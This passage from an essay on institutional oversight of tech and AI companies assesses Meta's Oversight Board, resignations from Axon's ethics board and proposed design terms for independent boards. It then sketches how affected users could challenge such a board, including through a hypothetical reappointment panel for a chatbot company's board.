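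The adoption rate also counts every recommendation equally. Turner reports one useful change, which is that Meta now tells users more specifically when it has removed their content after a government reported it as illegal. Over a year, the share of affected users who received a notice rose by 9 percent on Facebook and 16 percent on Instagram. This matters to a journalist who wants to know whether her government got her post removed, but a correction to the wording of a help page would count just as much. A board can also raise its rate by recommending things the company was likely to do anyway.

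An outsider could produce a better measure by grading each recommendation, before Meta replies, on how many people it would help and how much it would cost the company. Users might then learn that Meta accepts nearly all the cheap recommendations and half of the expensive ones, which is far more informative than a single percentage. Affected people should also have a say in the grading, because a change that looks minor to a lawyer may be the one a harassed teenager most wants.

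Good relations with the company are hard to interpret as well. Kate Klonick said in the same podcast that senior people at Meta who had tried to stop the company from creating the Board had since changed their minds. She said Meta's policy staff love the Board because it does a lot of difficult thinking for them. This helps explain why Meta listens to the Board. But a board that tells a company how to solve its problems can come to resemble a consultant, and consultants rarely tell clients to give up something profitable.

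### Resignation

Members who lose confidence in a company can resign. Nine members of Axon's ethics board did so in 2022 over the company's plan for taser-carrying drones in schools. Axon paused the project at about the same time, but it was also facing wide public criticism, so it is hard to say how much the resignations contributed.

A resignation harms the company only if people notice. Resigning worked as a public protest at Axon because the members left together and gave their reasons. A member who leaves quietly for "personal reasons" tells outsiders nothing, and a confidentiality agreement may prevent her from saying more. Members with other jobs can resign more easily than those who depend on the salary, which is an argument for appointing part-time members or paying departing members for a few months.

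After a mass resignation, however, the company has fewer critics inside. When a coalition of advocacy groups called on the Oversight Board's members to resign over Meta's changes to fact-checking, Yoshino's "compared to what?" argument pointed to one reason to stay. If all the members had left, people whose posts were wrongly removed would have lost the only outside body with that level of insight into Meta. Only the members could decide whether the protest was worth that loss, even though the answer depended largely on those people's interests.

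A board could make its threat to resign more useful by saying in advance what would trigger it. The chatbot's board might announce that its members will resign if the company disobeys a binding ruling or withholds safety data for more than 90 days. The company would then know what to expect, and users could ask any member who stayed on after the 90 days why they had not resigned.

### The design terms proposed in 2026

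Yoshino and Lemos draw on much of this experience to list minimum requirements for overseers of frontier AI companies. They want the body to have irrevocable funding and members who serve fixed, staggered terms, can be removed only for cause, and publish reasons for their decisions. The body should have a defined remit that can adapt to new problems, and a duty to act on it. Its binding decisions should be clearly separate from its advice, and the company should have to respond publicly to both. They also want the body to apply outside standards, such as international human rights law, that the company can't change when they become inconvenient.

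This list offers good protection against a company because it covers most of the ways companies have undermined earlier boards, from dissolving them to ignoring them.

Nossel's September essay and the Oversight Board's open letter of 1 October made the wider case for independent oversight of AI. Yoshino and Lemos also take up Nossel's criticism that Claude's constitution has no enforcement mechanism. Agreement among these writers adds less support than it might seem to, because they all belong to the Board whose model they recommend. Yoshino and Lemos disclose their membership and say the Board is "far from perfect".

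A different proposal, in Just Security, relies less on any one institution and calls for several layers of oversight: independent boards, civil-society watchdogs, academic laboratories and "user councils". It counts Meta's Oversight Board as an existing layer, but a flawed one, partly because Meta created it. Only the user councils would consist of affected people, or at least of those who use the product. Having several layers also makes it harder for a company to silence all its critics by weakening one of them, though it gives the company more chances to choose the critic it likes best.

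Laux (2023), in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, argues that democracies earn trust by assuming that people with power will sometimes fail, and applies this to the humans who oversee AI systems. His six principles are a useful standard of comparison: justification, periodical mandates, collective decisions, limits on each institution's powers, transparency, and what he calls justiciability and accountability. They are meant mainly for public institutions, but he thinks they can be relevant to private ones.

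Most of them have a counterpart in the list from Yoshino and Lemos. Published reasons provide justification, fixed terms provide periodical mandates, and a defined remit limits the body's powers. The clearest gap is justiciability, the ability to challenge a decision before a court or similar institution. Their body can challenge the company, but their list doesn't say who can challenge the body. For example, if the chatbot's board has a duty to investigate serious harm but does nothing about Region C, where the chatbot keeps missing signs of distress, users there need a way to enforce that duty.

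### How affected people could challenge the body

Cohen and Suzor call the missing quality public contestability. People should be able to organise against decisions that don't serve the public interest, and governance should respond when they do. Suzor sits on the Oversight Board, so this standard comes partly from an insider. It is demanding, and it applies to boards as well as companies. *Contesting the public interest in AI governance* identifies three conditions for public contestability: people must be able to organise, power must be divided among several institutions, and people must have sources of information that the powerful don't control.

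Most procedures for complaining about AI or online platforms deal with individuals one at a time, which makes it harder for people to organise. Groups can put informal pressure on companies, but companies respond more to groups that bring in revenue. A board could let associations file complaints on behalf of many people, and publish the criteria for which associations qualify so that it doesn't choose its own critics by inviting only groups it already knows.

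Dividing power among several bodies lets people turn to another when one fails them. The errors and illegality of Australia's Robodebt scheme came to light through many channels, including complaints to the department, social media campaigns, journalists, a class action, an ombudsman, parliamentary inquiries and a royal commission. If welfare recipients had been able to appeal only to one board, and that board had accepted the government's calculations, the errors might have stayed hidden much longer. In the European Union, users can already take many disputes with platforms to Appeals Centre Europe as well as to Meta's Board. Having another forum gives users a mild sanction against a board that treats them badly, although it works better for single posts than for general policies.

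Independent information lets people judge the board as well as the company. The board could publish its members' dissents, its attendance records and a random sample of the complaints it turned down, with private details removed. This would be useful partly because some of it would embarrass the members. An outside researcher could also use it to check whether people who complain in some languages fare worse.

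None of these measures lets affected people replace a body's members. If they could, members would be tempted to ignore abuse of an unpopular minority, because protecting that minority may anger most users and lose the members their seats. Grant and Keohane suggest a way to limit this danger when they discuss trustees. Trustees have discretion, so they are judged on whether they performed their duties faithfully and used their powers for their proper purposes, and an unpopular decision doesn't by itself fail that test.

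The chatbot's board could apply this through reappointment. Suppose its members serve three-year terms that can be renewed once. Each year a panel of 60 people reviews the five members whose terms are ending. Forty of the panelists are drawn by lot from users, and groups that speak for third parties nominate the other 20. The panel reads the members' rulings and a sample of rejected complaints, questions the members in public and publishes its findings. It also votes on whether those finishing a first term may serve another. The panel can't change a ruling, and the company has no vote.

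This would give affected people a way to punish members without letting them dismiss one in the middle of a controversial case. Members who want a second term might still try to please the panel. It also could not make members accountable to everyone, since a panel of 60 stands in for 50 million users and an unknown number of third parties. A founder who thinks the risk to independence is too great could choose single terms and keep the public questioning. Users would then get explanations but could not punish members, and the board should say so when it claims to answer to them.
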